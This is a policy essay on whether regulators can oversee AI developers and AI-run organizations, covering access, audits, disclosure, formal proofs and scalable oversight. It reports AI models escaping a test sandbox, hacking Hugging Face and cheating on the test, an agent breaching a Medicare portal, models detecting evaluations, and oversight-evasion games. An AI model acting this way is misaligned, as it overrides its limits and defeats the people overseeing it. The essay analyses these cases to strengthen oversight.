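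Another speaker in the same debate said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A foreign government's access thus depends on the developer's home government as well as on the developer, and higher salaries at the British institute could not change that.

The institute also uses this access to attract recruits, so if a developer stopped cooperating, the institute would find it harder to hire as well as to test. This gives it good reason to stay on friendly terms with the developers, and it recently expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind. There is no evidence that it has softened a finding to protect its access, but outsiders would find this hard to detect.

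Anyone can download and test open-weight models without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator cut off by every developer could therefore still learn roughly what the most capable released models could do half a year earlier, but much less about how a particular company trains and controls its newest models.

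Until August 2026 the EU was in much the same position as Britain. After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, it offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had no power to require it. Since August 2 the AI Office has been able to require access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

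Using these powers takes skill and good security. Interpretability methods need access to a model's internal activity. If the AI Office had that access, hackers who broke into its systems might be able to steal valuable information about the model. The office would need security staff as well as evaluators, and a developer could reasonably object to handing over more than the office can protect.

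### Evidence that developers write themselves

The AI Act does not require a regulator to approve an AI system before it goes on sale. In most cases the company decides which risk category its system falls into, which duties follow and whether it has met them. Those decisions are often difficult. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40 percent to a risk category.

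Developers of the most capable AI models write their own safety reports, much as banks estimate their own risk. But a bank's supervisor can compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. If an AI developer predicts that a catastrophe has less than a one in a thousand chance of happening, several years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the prediction was right.

The code of practice gives developers an even larger role after a serious incident. The developer investigates what happened and proposes what regulators should do about it. The Commission can reject the proposal and order something else, but its staff would need their own understanding of the incident to do so confidently. Without it, they will depend on the developer for both the explanation and the remedy.

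Regulators may not know about an incident until the company reports it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on the test they were taking. This happened during OpenAI's own evaluation, which an outside regulator would not normally see.

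In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". This was mainly an information gap, because a better-paid AI regulator would not have learned of the breach any sooner unless it had been monitoring OpenAI's agents or the portal itself. Requiring companies to report breaches promptly, with penalties for delay, would do more to close that gap than higher pay.

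Reporting duties have limits, however. The AI Act requires a company to report a serious incident when it can establish a causal link to its model or system. When an agent uses several companies' tools, it can be hard to tell which component caused the harm, and each company may believe another is responsible. The company also has to notice the incident. McCarty's warning about strict regulators applies here too, because a developer that expects a heavy fine may put less effort into looking for incidents.

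The AI Office has opened other channels that do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Employees of AI companies can report concerns through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a developer's model can complain about it directly. An engineer's tip could tell the office something its officials would not have known to ask about, but the office would still need someone able to judge whether the engineer was right.

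American oversight relies more on trust. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the center that became CAISSI. In September 2026, after the reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, President Trump asked companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether they did. Developers may not always prefer a weak overseer. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, and a company may want a credible public body to vouch for its models.

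### What the first information requests can achieve

The AI Office used its new powers almost immediately. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to companies that provide general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast reported, with a date five days later, that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Companies whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers such as a loss of control, had to answer extra questions.

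Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office can use the requests to find out which companies have done the required paperwork, which is useful and does not take deep technical skill.

Reading the answers should also be manageable. If 30 companies each sent 500 pages, the 71 people in the two enforcement units would each have about 210 pages to read, so Wagner's account of agencies overwhelmed by documents may not apply yet. Verifying the answers is much more work, because the office may have to design its own tests.

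Even the AI Act's fines may not deter false reports if the office can rarely detect them. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the office checked half of all reports and detected 10 percent of the false ones it checked, the expected fine for a false report would be at most €30 million. That developer takes in nearly €400 million a week, so a false report that brought a major release forward by a week or two might well be worth the risk.

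The example assumes that developers think only about money, but many of their employees care about safety for its own sake. It also leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if the company were caught.

### Buying expertise from private auditors

Governments could also get expertise from private auditors, which do not have to follow civil service pay scales. METR, for example, pays its technical staff salaries fairly close to the developers' base pay. An auditor can work for several governments at once, so they do not each need their own specialist in, say, AI agents that attack computer networks. The best specialists could then examine more models than they could at a single agency.

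The journalist Veronica Irwin reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (November 2026) that auditors have staffing problems too. They hire from the same small group of specialists as developers and public bodies, and they usually cannot offer shares that might make an employee rich. A government that hires auditors may draw specialists away from its own institute. Requiring every developer to undergo an audit would raise demand for auditors faster than new ones could be trained, which could lead to higher fees and hastier audits in the short run.

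Agencies can sometimes buy a test instead of hiring an auditor. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI could run such a test on many models without having to design it, but would still need a chemist to judge whether a high score means that a model could help someone make a weapon or only that it can answer textbook questions.

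A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much, so an auditor with few clients has a reason to find less. The regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, much as fees from banks fund the OCC. Auditors would still need access to the models, so this would work best where the law can require developers to give it, as it now can in the EU.

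A regulator with few experts could check the auditors by occasionally having two of them audit the same model independently. If only one found a serious weakness, even a nonspecialist would know to ask why. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because auditors who use the same methods tend to miss the same problems. Each double audit would also require twice as many specialists, who are already in short supply.

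## Would AI-run organizations make their overseers dependent whatever the law says?

An AI-run organization could make its overseer dependent even if the law fully protected the overseer's budget, appointments and staff. But this is not inevitable, because an overseer can buy AI expertise of its own and can refuse permission for things it does not understand. The argument that the law cannot prevent dependence has three premises and a conclusion:

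1. An AI-run organization will exceed its overseers in speed, volume of work and skill.
2. Its overseers will therefore have to use the organization's own explanations of what it does.
3. Formal insulation protects overseers' motives, not their understanding.
4. The organization can therefore steer even a fully insulated overseer.

No one has yet studied a fully AI-run organization under a regulator, and the nearest evidence comes from small experiments. *Regulating AI Agents* cites Project Vend, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop. Shen, Zhu and colleagues built simulated consultancies and software teams out of AI agents for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). Neither project tested how such an organization would affect an overseer.

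### Speed, volume and skill

AI may speed up an organization's work far more than it speeds up the people who oversee it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which expects AI to drive very rapid technological change, compares this to a century of normal progress with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official schedules add to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must give at least 15 days' notice of advisory meetings, which may be one reason it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

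Speed matters less if the organization has to wait for permission. An AI-run manufacturer might design an aircraft in a week and still have to wait a year for a certificate. Speed is a bigger advantage for a bank or an online service, which keeps operating while its overseer investigates.

An overseer can check a large volume of decisions by taking a random sample. If 2 percent of an AI-run lender's decisions are faulty, a sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one faulty decision, whether the lender makes ten thousand decisions a year or ten million. But the overseer has to be able to recognize the fault, and a sample of this size will usually miss very rare faults.

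Skill is therefore the more serious problem. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has reported that advanced models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, teams of agents met business goals better than a single agent running the same model. Human overseers will probably fall behind AI-run organizations in many fields if they work without AI, but they may keep up if they use it.

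### Relying on the organization's explanations

Regulators normally expect a firm to be able to explain its decisions and the causes of its failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI autonomy undermines this expectation, because the language models behind AI agents are still hard to explain.

A model can also give a convincing explanation that is wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses governments' own use of AI, describes a system that denies a benefit claim and cites factors that did not determine the result. If an AI-run lender explained its refusals this way, an overseer could approve the lender's stated criteria without learning the criteria it used.

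Even an accurate explanation can leave out important choices. A developer has to decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the EU does not require developers to disclose these as decisions. Suppose a developer reports 500 tests without a failure. The EU's AI Office could have every result and still not know whether the developer planned 500 tests or stopped early because the results looked good. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

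But overseers do not always have to take an organization's word. They can compare its explanations with how its systems behave in similar cases, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends. They can also demand better explanations. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* (2026) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance on AI if they make its output much easier to check, or if people have an incentive to engage with the task. Overseers could therefore reject any explanation that does not cite evidence they can check. This is close to what less expert officials should do in Hakenes and Schnabel's model.

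### When disclosure stops helping

Rost argues that disclosure helps with some kinds of opacity and not others, and distinguishes six:

| Source of the opacity | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps information secret | Software that advises judges on sentencing | Yes |
| There is too much to review | Over 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Standards bodies turn legal goals into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
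| No one can measure what matters | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| The system detects a test and changes its behavior | Testing by the AI Security Institute | No |
| The firm writes and interprets its own rules | AI developers' voluntary commitments | No |

Rost distinguishes ordinary information asymmetry from the problem here, a comprehension gap that keeps growing as AI improves. Rost calls the missing condition "cognitive comparability", meaning that the overseer can evaluate the system independently. Hiring more people of the same ability would help an overseer that was only short of time, but it might not close a comprehension gap.

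The distinction is sound, but Rost's examples mix two problems. An overseer may be unable to understand a complete and honest record, or the record may be easy to understand but misleading because the system behaved differently when it recognized a test. The second problem could mislead an expert as well as a beginner. In a study Rost cites, models recognized safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy.

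Rost suggests that whether disclosure can govern a system depends on whether the system adapts to oversight, rather than on how capable it is. Disclosure should still work for a powerful protein-folding system, but might not for a less capable system that responds strategically. If that is right, a skill gap alone does not make disclosure fail. But an AI-run organization would probably adapt to its regulator, as firms run by people do.

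Rost also says people can reasonably trust human experts whose work they cannot check, because rival experts criticize each other and outsiders can look at their track records and conflicts of interest. Rost thinks the most advanced AI has no comparable community. This seems overstated, since several companies now have models of similar ability and an overseer can ask one company's model to criticize another's. Such criticism is less useful if the models share the same blind spots.

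To look for patterns in real institutions, Rost rated six arrangements on six criteria, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct or stop an AI system. Each of the 36 ratings is strong, adequate, strained or failing. Setting aside nuclear inspection, which is only an analogy, the numbers of strained or failing ratings, in order of increasing AI capability relative to the overseers, are:

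- three for sentencing software
- one for AI medical devices
- three for the AI Act
- four for the AI Security Institute
- six for developers' voluntary commitments.

These ratings give little support to the claim about disclosure. The voluntary commitments combine the most capable AI with the weakest institutions, and Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate their effects. Rost says that excluding these commitments would leave too few cases to support even a hypothesis about a trend.

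Another problem is that Rost's reasons for some of the ratings don't concern whether overseers understand AI. On legitimacy, Rost marks down the AI Security Institute because no legislation created it and its remit kept changing, and the voluntary commitments because they have no democratic authorization. Rost, who runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, also made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses.

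The comparison with nuclear inspection is more persuasive. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one. Even with more disclosure, AI evaluators would still have nothing comparable to count, and their tests could still show that a model has an ability but not prove that it lacks one.

### What insulation leaves open

Experience with human institutions supports the claim that insulating overseers by law does not make them understand what they oversee. The FDIC had protected funding and special pay authority, but its examiners seem to have missed weaknesses at Signature Bank for years. Insulation can help indirectly, though. A secure budget can pay for experts, a long term gives officials time to learn, and officials who are hard to dismiss risk less by admitting they are confused.

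Many conflict-of-interest rules were also written for people. A ban on owning a company's shares or negotiating a job with it would not stop an agency from analyzing the company with an AI model the company had built. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the rules to the tools overseers use.

An organization could steer an insulated overseer without lying or offering it anything. Suppose an AI-run electricity company asks to reduce its safety margin and submits three options, each with an accurate 2,000-page analysis. If the overseer can only choose among the three, the company has already made most of the decision. An overseer with its own analysts could work out a fourth option, and one with the power to refuse could keep the existing margin.

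### Fewer people to talk, more records to read

Employees often know what a firm is hiding, and they can resign, testify, complain to a regulator or go to work for one. Suppose 100 employees know about a serious fault and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead and all react the same way, the chance could be as low as 2 percent.

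Shen and colleagues found that AI agents can work around a colleague who objects. They based their ten consultancy tasks on conduct that US agencies had penalized. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

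Teams of AI agents scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point scale of ethical behavior. The gap was 2.27 points after the researchers excluded cases in which the AI refused the task. One cause was that agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked its ethical limits. In an organization that divides work this way, there may be no single agent that knows enough to report an ethical problem.

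These were simulations, and the main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have surpassed. People ignore objectors too, as FAA managers did when they overruled their own experts. The law could require AI agents to report wrongdoing, but the organization running them might be able to change their instructions.

The same loss could occur inside the overseer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. A regulator that replaced its examiners with AI might have nobody to object if its leaders chose to overlook a problem.

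In other ways, an AI-run organization could be easier to inspect. Human executives can agree on something by phone and leave no record. The agents built by Shen and colleagues communicated through emails or a ticketing system, so the researchers could read their messages and look for the causes of bad behavior. An overseer could also run copies of an agent through the same situation many times, which is impossible with a chief executive.

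*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely on records that computer systems make automatically as events happen, because an agent's later account of its own behavior is unreliable. These records are useful only if the overseer has a right to all of them and can analyze them.

Overseers could also work inside the organization. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Such a team might pick up the kind of soft information that bank examiners get from visits, but it would learn less in an organization with few people to talk to.

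### Buying skill instead of hiring it

A regulator can run a thousand copies of a skilled AI model, which it cannot do with its best examiner. Civil service pay scales do not apply to models, and the regulator may pay much the same price for one as the organization it oversees. An agency that could never offer a derivatives specialist $450,000 a year might be able to afford a model that values derivatives just as well.

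A gap in access to models and computing power would then partly replace the pay gap. Suppose an AI-run organization spends $1 billion a year on computing and its overseer spends $10 million at the same prices. The overseer could examine 1 percent of the organization's work with as much computing power as the organization used to do it. That might be enough if the overseer could choose which 1 percent, but probably not if every part needed checking.

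Money alone may not buy access to the best models. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Anthropic limited an early version of its Mythos model to about 200 organizations, including the US government. The government has since begun deciding which companies and other bodies may use the newest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

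The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been subject to both kinds of control. The US order of June 2026 cut it off from Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners. By then it had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

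ENISA's access to OpenAI's models suggests how an agency could avoid depending on the company it is examining. If it used OpenAI's model to examine Anthropic, it would still rely on the industry, but not on Anthropic. It would still need to test the model for bias, since competitors can have common interests, such as lighter regulation. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) warns that AI suppliers could use their position to evade oversight, and that officials might unknowingly rely on systems that someone had subtly shaped to advance an agenda.

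*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that governments may need to develop their own AI systems for core government functions. A public model would remove the supplier's influence. But if it were much weaker than the organization's own models, the expertise gap would return.

Governments also have to use the tools. Forethought found that the US government was adopting AI more slowly than private firms, partly because of outdated computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and a shortage of technical staff. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that adoption has since accelerated, although a handful of large agencies account for most of the use. A small regulator may therefore be able to buy an excellent model but have nobody qualified to choose one, test it or notice its mistakes. Pay would still matter in filling those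 few jobs, and Forethought recommends higher salaries for skilled technical staff.

### Can legal power make up for ignorance?

Regulators have always known less than the firms they oversee, but their legal powers have constrained those firms anyway. A bank must obey an order to raise capital even though its managers understand its loans better than the supervisor does. Rost accepts part of this argument, noting that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works.

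Anthropic had to obey a US government order in June 2026, even though it presumably understood its models far better than the government did. The order barred foreign nationals from the company's newest models. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to disable the models for all customers, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after the two sides agreed on safeguards.

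Legal power works best for an ignorant overseer if the organization needs permission before it acts. The overseer can then legitimately refuse because the organization has not shown that its plan is safe, even if the overseer could not have found the flaw itself. Legal power also works if the law sets a limit that the overseer can measure, such as the Basel Committee's floor on banks' risk-weighted assets. Permission is a weaker safeguard if the organization can talk the overseer into giving it, as happened with the 737 MAX.

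Deciding when to shut down an organization that is already operating requires more knowledge. If *p* is the probability that it will cause a disaster, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of stopping it, a shutdown is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a shutdown $500 million. The overseer should order the shutdown if the probability of disaster is above 5 percent. If it cannot tell whether the probability is 1 percent or 20 percent, it has the power to act but no good basis for deciding whether to use it. A short pause might cost only $20 million. If the pause prevented the disaster, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 percent. Ignorance therefore does less damage when an overseer can stop something briefly and cheaply while it finds out more.

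An overseer uses its power arbitrarily when it cannot connect an order to evidence, treats similar cases differently, or gives an organization no way to work out how to comply. Transformer criticized the June order on these grounds, because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) had apparently prompted the order. An overseer that acts on reports it cannot assess may be steered by rivals of the company it oversees, even if it escapes that company's own influence.

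Clear public rules would help, but the United States has not published the framework it now applies to advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. A company cannot comply with a threshold it does not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently. This secrecy could remain a problem even if the officials were experts.

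Courts can limit arbitrary power by demanding reasons. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The designation had not followed established procedures and was "arbitrary and capricious", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The judge found that the government had retaliated against a critic, so the case is not an example of an overseer acting out of ignorance. But an overseer acting in good faith would also have to give a court its reasons, and it might struggle to defend them if it had taken them from the organization's competitors.

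The threat of a shutdown is also less credible if society cannot do without the organization. If an AI-run company operated a country's payment system and nobody else could run it, *C* might be so large that the overseer would never shut the company down, however well it understood the danger. Lawmakers could keep the threat credible by requiring a second supplier, or trained people who could take over, before the company became indispensable.

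## Can an overseer check an organization more capable than itself?

An overseer can check some of a more capable organization's work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. How much this helps depends on how much of its work the organization can present in a form that is easy to check, and on what the overseer can do about the rest.

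### Simple rules

One option is for the overseer to limit something it can measure and ignore the organization's own account of its risks. Haldane and Madouros, who both worked at the Bank of England, argued for this approach in banking in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

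They compared two measures of capital at about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed or needed government help in the crisis that followed. The complex measure divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, often calculated with the bank's own models. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, skips the weighting:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets.

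The risk-weighted ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the leverage ratio was 1.2 percentage points lower on average at the banks that failed, a statistically significant difference.

Haldane and Madouros's explanation is that complex models estimate too many numbers from too little data. A large bank's models could contain several million estimates based on at most a few decades of history, so they partly reflect chance events in that period. In a test on US banks, a formula that combined five indicators of a bank's health predicted failures less accurately than each indicator did alone when the formula was based on data from only 100 banks. Even with data from 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

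But the main result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 mostly small US banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One possible reason is that US banks already had to meet a leverage rule, which may have pushed them toward riskier assets. The main objection to simple rules is that a measure can predict failure well while nobody is trying to satisfy it, then stop working once it becomes a requirement. There was no international leverage rule in 2006, so the result for large banks cannot show how well the ratio would work after they had adapted to one.

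Banks can also exploit complex rules, as the German banks that underreported their risks did. Kwak (2012) notes that supporters of simple rules consider them harder to game. Haldane and Madouros suggest giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio equal weight, which makes each harder to exploit. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and must keep a leverage ratio of 4 percent and a risk-weighted ratio of 8 percent. If its models understate risk by giving its assets an average weight of 30 percent, the risk-weighted rule would let it hold $167 billion of assets, but the leverage rule limits it to $100 billion. If it switches to risky loans with an accurate weight of 100 percent, the risk-weighted rule limits it to $50 billion. A bank that held risky loans and also understated their risk could get around the $50 billion limit, but not the $100 billion limit.

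Simple rules still require expertise, because someone has to choose the measure and the level. The international standard agreed after the crisis set the minimum leverage ratio at 3 percent. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure. They want fewer supervisors with much more experience, which might mean paying each of them more. Simple rules may also work only if the firms become simpler. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that Haldane offered banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform.

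An overseer of an AI-run organization could cap how much money the organization moves in a day, or forbid some activities. A cap would limit the damage even if the overseer could not follow the organization's reasoning. But a more capable organization would probably find gaps in such a rule sooner than a bank would, for example by moving payments through a contractor that the cap did not cover.

### Proofs that are easier to check than to produce

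An overseer can also refuse permission until the organization supplies evidence the overseer can check. For software, the strongest such evidence is a machine-checked proof. This is a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property, written so precisely that another program, called a proof checker, can verify every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker is a small program that experts have verified, so the overseer does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof or match their skill.

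Until recently, such proofs cost too much for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

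*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for a project. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to finish. A proof checker can check the code instead, so an overseer may be able to check an organization's work even when there is too much of it for people to read.

### What a proof leaves out

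*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways a valid proof can still be useless to an overseer. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which benefits if customers believe that proofs need expert review, but most of their examples come from other people's research.

Many proofs concern a simplified description of a program. If the description is inaccurate, the proof may not apply to the program itself. When researchers asked Claude to describe part of Etcd, a data storage system, it produced something close to the published algorithm Etcd is based on. The description passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the code. Anthropic's project reduced this problem by proving properties of the compiled code,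 which is what a computer runs.

The other danger is that the proof is valid but doesn't establish what the overseer needs to know. In one test, researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false statement into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. Even without an impossible premise, a bank could prove something of little use, such as that it would survive any week in which depositors withdrew less than 5 percent of their money. That wouldn't show whether it could survive a bank run, when withdrawals could be much larger.

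The overseer therefore has to read the statement that the organization proved, along with its assumptions. These are much shorter than the proof, but checking them takes judgment that a proof checker cannot supply. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptographic software company Succinct, reports that people still had to audit the definitions and statements by hand. They found most of the problems only after building a tool to make that review easier.

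The properties Claude proved for the 123 libraries are also narrow. One is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That helps keep hackers out, but a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer. Much of what regulators care about, such as whether a lender treats its customers fairly, has no agreed mathematical definition. An overseer could still demand proof of a more limited claim, for example that an organization's payment software cannot send more than $1 million without a person's approval.

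Placing the burden of proof on an organization only works if it has to wait for the overseer's approval. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of an OpenAI model but could not properly test their final version. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and the public had only the company's word for it. If OpenAI had needed permission to release the model, the institute could have insisted on repeating the test first.

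### Random audits

For claims that nobody can prove, an overseer can check a sample. Suppose an AI-run organization files a report with 200 claims, of which 5 are false, and the overseer checks 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one false claim is roughly

1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)ᵐ,

where *s* is the share of claims the overseer checks, *r* is the chance that it recognizes a false claim when it checks one, and *m* is the number of false claims. Here *s* is 0.1 and *m* is 5. An examiner who recognizes every false claim finds at least one about 41 percent of the time, and one who recognizes half of them does so about 23 percent of the time.

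A 41 percent chance may be enough to keep the organization honest if a single false claim leads the overseer to check all the others or refuse permission. The overseer can also raise the chance by checking more claims, but how much this helps depends on what its examiners can recognize:

| Share of false claims the examiner recognizes | 20 claims checked | 100 claims checked | All 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
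| 100 percent | 41% | 97% | 100% |
| 50 percent | 23% | 76% | 97% |
| 5.4 percent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether AI models could recognize unsound research proposals. Llama 3.3, an older open model, recognized 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound. An examiner who recognized false claims at that rate would have to check all 200 claims to do about as well as a much better examiner who checked 20.

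With a harsher prompt, the model recognized 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. At those rates, an overseer that checked all 200 claims would flag about 53, of which only 3 would be false, and would then need someone able to identify those 3.

Hiring more examiners can make up for weak ones only if they make different mistakes. If ten examiners each checked every claim, for a total of 2,000 checks, and each had an independent 5.4 percent chance of recognizing a false one, they would find at least one false claim about 94 percent of the time. But if they miss false claims because none of them understands the subject, they will all miss the same ones.

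Choosing claims carefully can also make an audit more efficient. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used data on 192 language models to find the most informative questions in eight safety tests. These questions predicted a model's full score better than a random set of the same size, and for several tests about ten were enough. But an organization that could predict the questions might prepare for them, so an overseer should probably still choose some at random.

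### AI tools for overseers

AI could raise the share of false claims that an overseer recognizes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer difficult questions. Their answers were substantially better than both the chatbot's answers and their own unaided ones. So a tool that makes mistakes can still help an overseer. But the experiment did not test deliberate deception, which an overseer might face from an organization under investigation.

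In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied whether overseers can check systems more capable than themselves. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to evade oversight and another tries to catch it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in computer code and the overseer looks for it. They measured differences in general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven.

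The overseer's chances fell as the gap in ability grew. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, the chain would succeed about half the time in a debate game and about one time in ten in the other three games. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 percent of the time would all succeed only about 51 percent of the time. The games are much simpler than real oversight and the models were from early 2025, so the exact figures matter less than the fall in success as the gap grows.

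Overseers also need to judge whether an organization's safety plans are any good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers were the preferences of experienced researchers, who had first discussed their disagreements in pairs. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

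With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell which model is best. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers also found the task hard, and their estimated agreement before they discussed the proposals was only 53 percent.

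Models seem to do better when someone can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, found that AI agents could significantly reduce ten measurable faults in other models, such as deception and flattering users. The same seems to be true in bank supervision, where Agarwal and colleagues found that machine-learning models forecast more accurately than examiners' ratings on narrow tasks. A supervisor could use such forecasts to decide which banks to examine first and have people rate the banks' managers.

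frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can safely give even an untrusted AI a task whose result is easy to verify, but still have to decide what is worth measuring. An overseer could therefore use AI to repeat an organization's 500 safety tests and look for errors. It would have less reason to trust the same AI's opinion on whether those were the right tests.

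### When the tool shares the organization's errors

An overseer may use an AI tool supplied by the organization it oversees. That organization could tamper with the tool, but a tool can also fail without tampering if it shares the faults of the system it examines.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are AI models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other's fixation but was worse at detecting its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word. An overseer that built its inspection tool from the organization's own model might therefore miss the fault it was looking for.

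A second tool helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If each misses 30 percent of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. The mistakes of models from different companies may be neither independent nor identical, because the models learn from much of the same text.

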